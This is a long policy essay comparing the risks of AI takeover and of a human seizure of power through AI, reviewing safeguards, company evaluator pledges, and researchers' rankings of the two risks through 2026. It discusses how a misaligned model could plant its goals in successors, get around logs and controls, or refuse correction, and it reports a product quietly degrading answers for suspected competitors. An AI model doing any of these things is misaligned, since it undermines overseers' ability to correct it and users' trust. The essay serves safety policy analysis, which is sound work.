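He starts by claiming that today's models live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. AI companies reward models for appearing kind and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than parents can monitor a child.

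Readers of the forum version had some evidence on both sides. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, compared with about 37% for people. But in another experiment GPT-4 never forgave a betrayal, and in a third, groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other constantly. The models had no money at stake. One reader thought that Claude was nice only because its developers had told it to play a nice character, and that nobody knew what it would do with absolute power.

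Davidson worries most that models will increasingly learn from automated tasks, where a computer checks the result and kindness isn't rewarded. This training might lead them to like steady progress and well-organised code, and to dislike seeing that they are behind schedule. An AI with these preferences might make the future efficient but nearly worthless to people.

Davidson compares only the people and AI systems that would seize power, since most would not. He thinks an AI's values are harder to predict than a person's, so AI systems could have better values on average but worse values among those that seize power. As an invented example, suppose people's values average 50 on a scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems' values average 60, with a standard deviation of 25. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the people who would do so average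 about 26 and the AI systems about 18.

Davidson says this picture is partly misleading, because whether an AI takes over depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects rules and accepts correction. If an AI did take over, training would have failed to make it accept correction, but its other values might still be fairly good. One reader added that the relevant cases for deciding whether to work on alignment are near misses, where alignment almost succeeded and the AI probably kept some human values.

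The people who seize power would probably be worse than average too. Davidson expects them to be more narcissistic, manipulative and callous. But a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less need to do the terrible things rulers often do to keep power. AI might also change who can seize power, since a plotter with an obedient AI workforce needs less talent for dominating people than a general who has to win over his officers.

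Cruelty is the clearest reason to fear a human ruler more than an AI. A human ruler might hurt people out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to enjoy anyone's suffering. Some readers agreed that being killed by an indifferent AI could be better than suffering severely under a cruel ruler. Another thought that almost nothing short of endless torture could be as bad as extinction.

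The risk of extinction is the clearest reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human one. Hardly anybody wants humanity to die out, but an AI could cause it while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. Davidson doubts that AI goals would be so alien, because people and models tend to divide the world into similar concepts. A critic replied that systems often learn something other than what their trainers intended, such as detecting rulers in medical photographs instead of tumours. The critic added that the goals of more complex systems may be harder to recognise.

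Other readers debated whether a dictator would keep people alive. One argued that past conquerors spared people because they needed them, and that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. Another replied that even dictators want other people to love them or cower before them. The first reader expected AI companions to satisfy that desire just as well. Neither had much evidence, because every ruler so far has needed other people.

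Human rule could also become **permanent** if the ruler had superhuman AI. There is usually more hope of change under a human ruler, who has to sleep, wants affection, can be physically harmed, and eventually dies, perhaps leaving power to kinder children. As long as people exist, things might improve. But superhuman AI might give a ruler medicine that stops ageing and guards that no assassin can get past. Davidson told Filan that he finds it easy to imagine such a regime lasting a very long time. Unlike the officers who gave up power in Ghana, a ruler with enough AI would not need the rest of society to keep the country running.

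Accountability might disappear whether people or AI seize power. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would probably not use its lead in AI to dominate everyone else, because it has many powerful groups, some friendly to other countries, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad cheaply. A dictator could order all those companies to charge extortionate prices. He might also keep the economic benefits of a free market by letting people trade as they liked while loyal AI made the important decisions. For people abroad, the difference between the two governments may be smaller than it looks. A reader in Forethought's thread pointed out that even a government that came to power without a coup would not represent anyone outside its own borders.

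Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. A person with absolute power might make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from a rival, whereas an AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid them. He admits that a human ruler could avoid them too by taking the AI's advice. The AI's advantage would then depend on whether the ruler listened, and people who seize absolute power may be unlikely to listen.

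Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. One reader of Davidson's essay concluded the opposite, though with a lot of uncertainty. The case for fearing AI more is somewhat better, because extinction can't be undone, while a bad ruler might be removed. But that case weakens if AI could keep a ruler alive and in power indefinitely, and nobody can say much about the values of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

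Even someone who agrees with Davidson should usually want alignment to succeed. If extreme concentration of power is *w* times as bad as AI takeover, then on the figures used earlier the total harm is

0.5 × (1 − *a*) + 0.23 × *a* × *w*

This falls as *a* rises unless *w* is greater than 0.5 ÷ 0.23, or about 2.2. So better alignment makes things worse only if human rule is more than twice as bad as rule by misaligned AI.

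## Safeguards that reduce both risks and safeguards that trade one for the other

A chief executive who wanted to plant a loyalty in his company's next model would have to alter training data or code without anybody noticing. A misaligned model would have to do much the same to pass on its own goal to a successor. Safeguards that make this harder reduce the risks of both AI takeover and a human seizure of power. Other safeguards change how much control people have over AI, which reduces one risk but increases the other.

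| Safeguard | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of a human seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits with access to training data and code | Lower | Lower |
| Security that binds senior executives | Lower | Lower |
| Logs of internal use | Lower | Lower |
| Disclosure of capabilities | Lower, unless it helps rivals go faster | Lower |
| A slower pace | Lower | Lower, if it applies to everybody |
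| Several suppliers and divided command for military AI | Lower | Lower |
| One central project | Probably lower | Higher |
| Restricting dangerous models | Little direct change, but less misuse by outsiders | Higher |
| Strict obedience | Lower, if the obedience is real | Higher |
| Refusal of illegitimate orders | Higher, if the systems also refuse correction | Lower |

### Checks on plotters and on misaligned models

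An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought's report on coups recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. Planting a hidden loyalty may take very specific techniques, which could leave traces in these records even if the finished model behaves perfectly. Audits are probably better at finding planted loyalties than accidental misalignment, which involves no deliberate edit, but the same access helps with both.

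The chief executive can weaken an audit by withholding records, or end it by cancelling the auditor's contract. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought proposes, as a fallback, that an internal team audit with greater access and outsiders with less. But the internal team works for the chief executive, and a large customer would have more influence over him. If a defence ministry bought only models that outsiders had fully audited, he would lose the ministry's contract by refusing an audit, and with it the chance to put a model secretly loyal to him into the army.

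Corporate security usually protects a company from outsiders and junior staff, while senior executives can ask for exceptions. Forethought considers those executives the most serious threat and wants security that holds against them too. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, several people would review all the code, and anyone who wanted to use a model without its safeguards would need other people's permission. These rules would also stop a misaligned model from changing its successor by itself.

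The company could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if somebody alters the file, and store it in several safe places. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has tampered with the model since the fingerprint was taken, but not that nobody had done so before. Fingerprints also don't help with fine-tuning, the further training that researchers routinely give models during experiments, because it changes the model legitimately and can still remove its safeguards. Forethought therefore suggests having a team of testers try to get past all these protections, by getting hold of an unguarded model and by planting a loyalty in one.

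A chief executive could order the security team to make an exception for him, or replace the team. This would be harder if only the board could change the rules and he needed several colleagues to carry out the change. Once AI writes and reviews the code, he may not need any of them. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of the separate stages even then, but this would slow the company down and give him a respectable reason to drop the rule. It proposes developing security that takes very little of researchers' time, so that nobody can easily justify removing it.

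Logs of internal use record who is using a model, for what, and with how much computing power. Reviewers need to look at many sessions together, because each request in a plot may look innocent. People ordinarily ask for help with lobbying, or with finding software flaws so they can fix them. The same logs can show a model getting around its restrictions. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup.

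Whoever runs the logging system can turn it off, and a chief executive can tell that person to do it. Automatically sending a copy of the logs to an outside body wouldn't prevent this, but that body would see the records stop. The executive might then have to explain the gap to people he can't fire.

Disclosure lets others react before a company's lead becomes dangerous. Forethought wants companies to report the capabilities of all their models, including those that only staff use. Where publication would be risky, companies would give the full information to a significant number of employees, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties. Including the opposition matters because if only the president knew what a company had built, he could use the knowledge himself.

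Disclosure can also help rivals catch up, which is why Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions. More companies might then race near the frontier with less time for safety tests. Companies can partly address this by disclosing what a model can do and keeping the method private, but outsiders then have to take much of the evidence on trust, as they did with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. A company leader can stop voluntary disclosure at any time. The laws on internal use would limit him only a little, and a head of government could classify what the company had reported.

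A slower pace gives people more time to find misalignment and to make rules before armies and ministries adopt the systems. If everyone slows down, it also means that a lead of a given number of months produces a smaller gap in capability. A company that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival, and a government that slowed private companies while exempting its own project would give itself exclusive access.

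Any leading developer could undo a slowdown by ignoring it, and would be deterred only if it expected to be caught and penalized. In autumn 2026, there was no system for detecting violations and no penalty for them. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown while METR was still examining his own company's acceleration.

The coup report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Other powerful people might resist if a leader cut off their information or their say in decisions, because they would lose something. Leaders also don't know in advance which of them will be able to seize power, so each has a reason to support limits on all of them. And many people would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up. This last reason fits Dr Reeves in Project Prometheus, who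 had no plan to take over until he had the means. But it is a guess about character, and it doesn't apply to someone who has wanted power all along.

### One project or several

The strongest argument for merging a country's AI projects is that the leader would have no close competitor. A single project could delay a model for six months of testing without losing customers to a rival. It could spend more on safety, and it would have one set of computers to protect from foreign spies and from AI systems trying to copy themselves to outside machines.

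But Forethought thinks a single project would make secret loyalties much harder to find. No rival would have comparable AI to check the project's work, and if the project audited itself, the AI systems it used might share the loyalty. With no competitors for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best models. If the army bought everything from it, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every system the army had.

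Some rough arithmetic shows how easily the gain could disappear. Suppose, as before, that AI takeover follows half of the failures of alignment and extreme concentration of power follows 23% of the successes. With a 70% chance that alignment succeeds, the total risk is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.311

Now suppose that a central project has enough extra time to raise the chance of success to 80%. If *c* is the new chance that extreme concentration follows success, the total stays the same when

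0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *c* = 0.311

This gives a *c* of about 0.26, so the ten-point improvement in alignment is worth having only if centralisation adds less than about three points to the 23%. Someone who thinks AI takeover is twice as bad as extreme concentration could accept a rise to about 33%. The inputs are invented or guessed, but a project that removed every domestic rival could plausibly add more than three points.

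The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because merging American companies would end the race between them but not the race with China, which governments usually give as a reason to hurry.

Forethought advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. If a government centralises anyway, Forethought would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, with several organisations selling access to the models the project trains. Legislators, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project, and no single official could make the major decisions alone. Most of these conditions are far easier to set before the project exists than once someone is running it.

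### Who gets to use dangerous models

Some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. If a model can help design a biological weapon, one malicious user is enough to cause a disaster, and a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Restricting such a model also gives hospitals, banks and power companies time to prepare.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues against relying on this approach. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a few private companies, in the name of safety, increasingly decide who can work on the best models and which research is allowed. He cites an Anthropic policy that let its product quietly make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed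 the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is less concerned with whether the policy was bad than with Anthropic having "assumed the decision was theirs to make."

He also argues that restriction makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He reasons that if AI could endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it, without having to join a secretive company. He proposes a research commons, an open project in which universities, companies and public funders share top researchers, leading models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He compares it to the early internet, which stayed open because particular people chose open protocols when large telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to prefer closed ones.

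This is a strong argument for letting more people examine the models, but a weaker one for letting more people use every ability the models have, because finding a flaw in a weapon design is a different problem from carrying out the design. Konwinski also concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. Those companies could therefore still have exclusive access to the strongest models, though outsiders could better understand what those models can do.

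Forethought tries to avoid the trade-off by considering who would have each ability. The risk of a coup is highest when only one person or group has a given ability. Sharing the ability with auditors, government safety institutes and several branches of government ends that exclusive access without giving it to terrorists. Withholding the ability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the restriction, because the first person to do so would be the only one who had it.

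Under the proposal, access would depend on the kind of ability. Weapons research would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first. Employees and auditors would share access to the models that do AI research, so that no one could use them to give an AI system a loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. Strategic advice would usually be available to the public. Where that was too dangerous, it would be available to the company's staff, all political parties and foreign governments.

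This is more practical than choosing between secrecy and openness, but someone still has to decide who is on the list. If the chief executive or the president decides, he can leave out the people most likely to oppose him.

### Obedience and refusal

The case for strict obedience begins with uncertainty about what a model has learned, which nobody can yet rule out. If a model has a mistaken goal, it does limited harm as long as it stops when people tell it to and accepts retraining, but a model that acts on its own judgement might refuse the correction because it believes it is right.

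Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replace them and obey every order, that check disappears. Forethought therefore wants AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a secret loyalty. It lists secret loyalties separately because planting one may not be illegal.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs its models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or civic participation. But the constitution was written for Anthropic's mainline, general-release models, and the Model Spec for the models behind OpenAI's products. A model that only staff use can fall outside both, and a helpful-only model does not refuse requests. The published rules are therefore least certain to cover the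 models that would be most useful to an insider trying to seize power.

A compromise is to train a system to refuse an illegitimate order but never to resist being switched off, corrected or retrained. Suppose a president orders the army's robots to close parliament, and they refuse. The delay may be enough to defeat a coup that depends on speed and surprise. But he can order the supplier to send new software, and the robots will accept it. If the update also needs the approval of a court or a legislative committee, he can't change the software on his own.

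A model's refusal to help someone seize power is only as effective as the limits on who can retrain it. A chief executive whose model refuses can have it retrained, unless the security rules also apply to him. Requiring more than one person to approve retraining gives up little protection against AI takeover, because people can still correct the model.

For armies, Forethought adds two rules that don't depend on a machine's judgement. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one. And the army should develop its systems with AI from several independent projects, so that one compromised model couldn't control them all. Both rules would also limit what a misaligned model could do. A head of government could try to suspend the rules in an emergency. The legislature may be best able to stop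 him through its control of military spending, but it would have to act before military robots were in service.

### What AI companies promised in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranks the actors he most fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He finds it "somewhat awkward to say" that companies like his own belong on the list. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to build for a takeover would be illegal or highly suspicious, but he thinks they might still use their products to brainwash their enormous numbers of users.

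Amodei doubted that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, could handle this. He suggested that companies might publicly commit not to privately build or stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, and not to use their products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their favour. The commitment on computing power is the most relevant to automated research, because it would cover a chief executive who secretly set a million AI workers to plan his rise to power. It would need to give a figure for "large" and name the body that the individual must answer to. Amodei said only that these ideas might have value, perhaps as part of a company's governance, and the essay doesn't commit Anthropic to any of them.

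The promises companies did make in September concern outside checks on safety. After Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies, Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do so. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators who have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

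On September 29, the heads of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for all of this. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the one-page document as voluntary and notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

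The signatories also left open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could help design a company's controls, examine a narrow part of them and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Her own firm sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

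Anthropic acted first on evaluators, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

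Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with four organisations that study AI models. Apollo Research sends six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, METR examines the largest training run, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

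Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say this falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without OpenAI's prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

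Apollo did win some protection. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

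### Whether this would stop a chief executive or a president

Outside evaluators can embarrass a company by publicly disagreeing with it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR did this work under an arrangement that predates the embedded programme. The disagreement became public even though Anthropic could redact the review.

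It is much less clear that evaluators would catch a chief executive plotting to seize power. Apollo's four questions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern models subverting control: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive isn't subverting the chief executive's control. Apollo's staff might notice something strange in the training data, but neither the four questions nor the accord's list of controls covers which executives can use the strongest model, or what they do with it.

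The company also chooses its evaluators, and no law makes it keep them. A chief executive could let their contract expire, or move sensitive work to a project the contract doesn't cover. Bad publicity, worried employees and the board committee would make this harder, and might well deter the opportunists Forethought has in mind. A determined plotter would mostly have to wait until the evaluators had left. Apollo acknowledged in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even honest findings may change little if the company gives them little weight in its decisions.

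Courts can act without the company's consent. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". But as he described it, the complaint is about models that escape their developers' control, and courts usually act after the harm.

These measures do little to constrain a head of government. The accord's four layers are duties for companies, and the Super Intelligence Force consists of the president's own officials. A president could still ask for a model without the usual refusals, and a company eager for the contract might agree. Forethought places some hope in companies' terms for selling AI to the state, because a government can't change those terms by itself. But a government can choose another supplier with looser terms.

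Amodei's January essay goes further on governments than the accord does. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly. Such a rule would bind a president, but the legislature would have to pass it, probably against that president's wishes.

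## Whether the two concerns have merged or the older ranking has returned

Researchers' rankings of the risks are better evidence than Apollo's questions for OpenAI, because an evaluation plan only shows what a company has agreed to let outsiders examine. Judging only by those questions, misalignment was the top concern again in November 2026, and the 2025 arguments about coups had made little difference.

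By late 2026, the two concerns could have been related in three ways. If the older ranking had returned, recent writers would put misalignment first and treat power as a side issue, while writers in 2025 would have ranked them differently. If the concerns had merged, writers would trace both to one cause, describe them as versions of one scenario and recommend the same safeguards. If concentration of power had become a separate concern of about the same rank as misalignment, writers would give it its own heading and remedies.

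These possibilities overlap. Somebody might think that automated research causes both dangers and still want a different law against each.

Rankings also measure different things. Suppose two dangers are equally large, and 1,000 people work on the first and 50 on the second. One more person adds 0.1% to the effort on the first and 2% on the second. A careers adviser would rank the second higher, while an insurer would rank them equally. Some authors also list a risk first only because it is the easiest to explain.

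### Rankings in 2025

80,000 Hours is the easiest to track, because it keeps a public list of the world's most pressing problems and explains its revisions. AI has topped the list since 2016. In an older profile of AI, Benjamin Hilton concentrated on what he saw as the biggest issue, AI systems that plan strategically and seek power for themselves. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) that its AI profile had mainly been about AI with goals at odds with human interests. It still considered that danger very pressing, but wrote that "as AI has advanced, more issues have come into view".

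One of those issues was extreme concentration of power. Rose Hadshar's profile of it, first published in April 2025 and updated that December, calls it "among the most pressing issues in the world". But 80,000 Hours labels the profile "exploratory" and advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already rejected the "all or nothing" view of alignment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). The paper lists ten challenges, beginning with AI takeover, followed by highly destructive technologies and then mechanisms that concentrate power. Later entries include space governance, and the last is "unknown unknowns".

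They treat power separately because of timing. If alignment succeeds, people can ask a superintelligence to solve many of the remaining problems. But an agreement to share power has to be in place before anyone has a superintelligence, because whoever gets it first would have little reason to sign. They therefore put preventing extreme concentration first on their list of things to do now. They suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

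MacAskill and Moorhouse also concede in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI governance was never only about misalignment, and they cite an earlier research agenda as an example. So the concern about power was not new in 2025, although it had become a higher priority.

Davidson made the strongest claim when he introduced the coup report in April 2025, calling the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". The first half of that phrase concerns the size of the danger, and the second concerns where another researcher would be most useful. He treated coups as a separate danger, but he also thought that the scenarios and safeguards overlap heavily, which fits the view that the two concerns have merged.

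He also suggested a tactical use for the overlap. If the world wouldn't slow AI development because of misalignment, perhaps because the evidence for it was weak, it might do so because of the risk of coups. One reader replied that a cynical leader who feared a coup might put his own allies in charge of the AI companies. That would protect him from his rivals, but nobody would propose it as a remedy for misalignment.

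Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, from the same month, comes closest to merging the two concerns. Its scenarios of loss of control and of people holding hidden power both start from the same secrecy, and Stix and colleagues don't say which is worse.

Others haven't changed their ranking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still puts misalignment first because, if nobody could control a superintelligence, it wouldn't matter who built it.

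In 2025, concentration of power therefore seems to have joined misalignment as a top concern. The writers who ranked concentration of power higher mostly kept misalignment at or near the top, and at least one prominent camp never accepted the higher ranking.

### Rankings in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine advising a major state on its security after a country of 50 million geniuses had appeared in about 2027. He lists five worries. The first is what the country itself wants. Assuming it follows instructions, the second is what terrorists might do with it, and the third is whether a dictator or a rogue company could use it to dominate the world. The fourth is economic disruption, and the fifth is indirect effects.

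He says people should worry about AI being used to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about its use for destruction by individuals and small groups. He makes no such comparison with misalignment. He rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, but considers it a real risk. His essay fits the third hypothesis best because he discusses an obedient country and a disobedient one in separate sections, with separate defences for each.

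The broadest statement was September's *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers to warn about losing control of AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

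The paper argues that an intelligence explosion would increase risk in three ways. Capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight and control, and checks on power could erode. Existing checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. The paper doesn't rank the three risks, but the worst outcome it names, human extinction, comes under loss of control.

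Their explanation is the clearest support for a merger, because in it one event causes all three dangers. Their remedies support it only in part. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how people oversee it, which could help against both loss of control and concentrated power. But the proposed reports include a group of indicators for loss of control and none for who can use the strongest systems. The measures on power come later, among the proposals for adapting to an intelligence explosion. These measures include having governments publish the rules their AI systems follow and giving citizens AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses.

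The paper also warns that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. The two concerns have not fully merged, since people still have to check whether a remedy for one makes the other worse.

Kokotajlo combined the concerns differently in an interview that aired on September 24. As Burg and Jekielek reported for The Epoch Times, he considers misalignment the core issue. If the companies did somehow stay in control of their superintelligences, he said, the result would be "the most insane concentration of power in a tiny group of people" in history. He wants the leading companies to be required to move resources from autonomous AI development to customers and medical research, which would give people more time to deal with both problems. He doesn't want to nationalise the industry, because that would just transfer the power to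 the president.

In November, Christiano put AI takeover at the centre of his lectures. He thinks the chance of takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and would still be exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. Loss of control was also the main concern when Meta's Alexandr Wang warned that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by citing Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. But Wang also said that every human should end up with more agency, which would not happen if a few people owned an obedient AI.

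| Source | Date | Place of misalignment | Place of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | March 2025 | First of ten challenges | Third of ten, but first among things to do now |
| Davidson on the coup report | April 2025 | Comparable in importance to coups | Comparable, and more neglected |
| Stix and colleagues | April 2025 | One of two scenarios | The other scenario |
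| Amodei | January 2026 | First of five risks | Third of five, but above misuse for destruction |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | September 2026 | Second of three risks | Third of three |
| Kokotajlo's interview | September 2026 | The core issue | The result if control succeeds |
| Christiano's lectures | November 2026 | The main danger | Absent from the published summary |

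In its 2026 list, 80,000 Hours ranks powerful AI systems misaligned with human values first and people using AI to seize and hold power second. It ranks problems by where more people are most needed, and misalignment comes first even though far more people already work on it.

Together these rankings fit the third hypothesis best, although "similar rank" needs qualifying. Concentration of power now has its own place near the top, but usually below misalignment. The September paper shows that researchers have partly merged the two concerns in how they explain them, but much less in what they want done. The older ranking can't have returned for most of these writers, because they never stopped ranking misalignment first. Public attention, however, did swing towards loss of control in the autumn of 2026.

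### Whether this amounts to a change in the field

Most of the evidence so far comes from a small number of people who know one another's work. Davidson co-wrote both the coup report and the September paper, which cites that report on needing fewer people to seize power. Eth, Davidson's co-author on the software intelligence explosion, also co-wrote the September paper. Hadshar co-wrote the coup report and then wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. An earlier 80,000 Hours page on power grabs directed readers first to the coup report and then to an interview with MacAskill, whose paper Forethought had published.

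According to the September paper's reference list, Davidson, Hadshar and Apollo's Charlotte Stix were among the many people who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review that the British government published, so the review is not a fully independent check. The paper cites the review on loss of control and the difficulty of oversight, but cites other works, including the coup report, on the erosion of checks on power.

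None of this makes the argument wrong, but four documents with Davidson's name on them are closer to one opinion than to four. The September paper adds some support because Hinton, Bengio and two senior people at rival AI companies signed a text that treats concentrated power as a major risk. Their signatures don't show that each of them would rank it equal to loss of control, since leaving the risks unranked may have been the easiest thing for 22 authors to agree on.

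Amodei and Kokotajlo are more independent of Forethought and of each other. Amodei runs an AI company, while Kokotajlo left one and now wants the leading companies to slow down. Both take concentrated power seriously, which is better evidence of a wider change than another report from Forethought's circle would be.

The closest thing to a survey is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

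Concentration of power comes up in six transcripts, as often as the fear of losing jobs or relevance, although the abstract lists it among the concerns participants raised most often. Eighteen transcripts contain the worry that automated research would amplify every other AI risk, and 17 contain the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. By the detailed counts, which are a better guide than the abstract, concentration of power was a minority concern even among people who took automated research seriously.

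We can't tell from the interviews how participants would have ranked concentrated power against misalignment, because misalignment has no category of its own. Part of it falls under AI outrunning human control, and part under the amplification of other risks. The sample also wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional connections. One author did the thematic coding. There was only one round of interviews, so we can't tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

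There seems to be no repeated survey that asks researchers to rank the two risks, and no published funding series that separates them. Headcounts are only slightly more informative. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. This suggests that opinion about concentrated power has moved further than effort has. Hadshar thought her profile was one of the only write-ups of the overall risk when she introduced it in the forum post *New 80k problem profile*.

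Research agendas have started to appear, including the one on secret loyalties. In May 2026, Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter published another, on the rule of law when AI does the work of the executive branch. Winter also co-wrote the September paper. Legal scholars as well as AI forecasters now write these agendas, but the group is still small.

### What might have caused the changes

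We can't tell from a new ranking alone why somebody adopted it. The obvious explanation is renewed expectations of rapid progress, since MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an intelligence explosion, as does the September paper. But rapid progress by itself should increase both concerns, because both require AI far stronger than today's.

The earlier illustration, with its rough figures of 50% and 23%, shows what else could change the order. If *a* is again the chance that alignment succeeds, the two risks are equal when

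0.5 × (1 − *a*) = 0.23 × *a*

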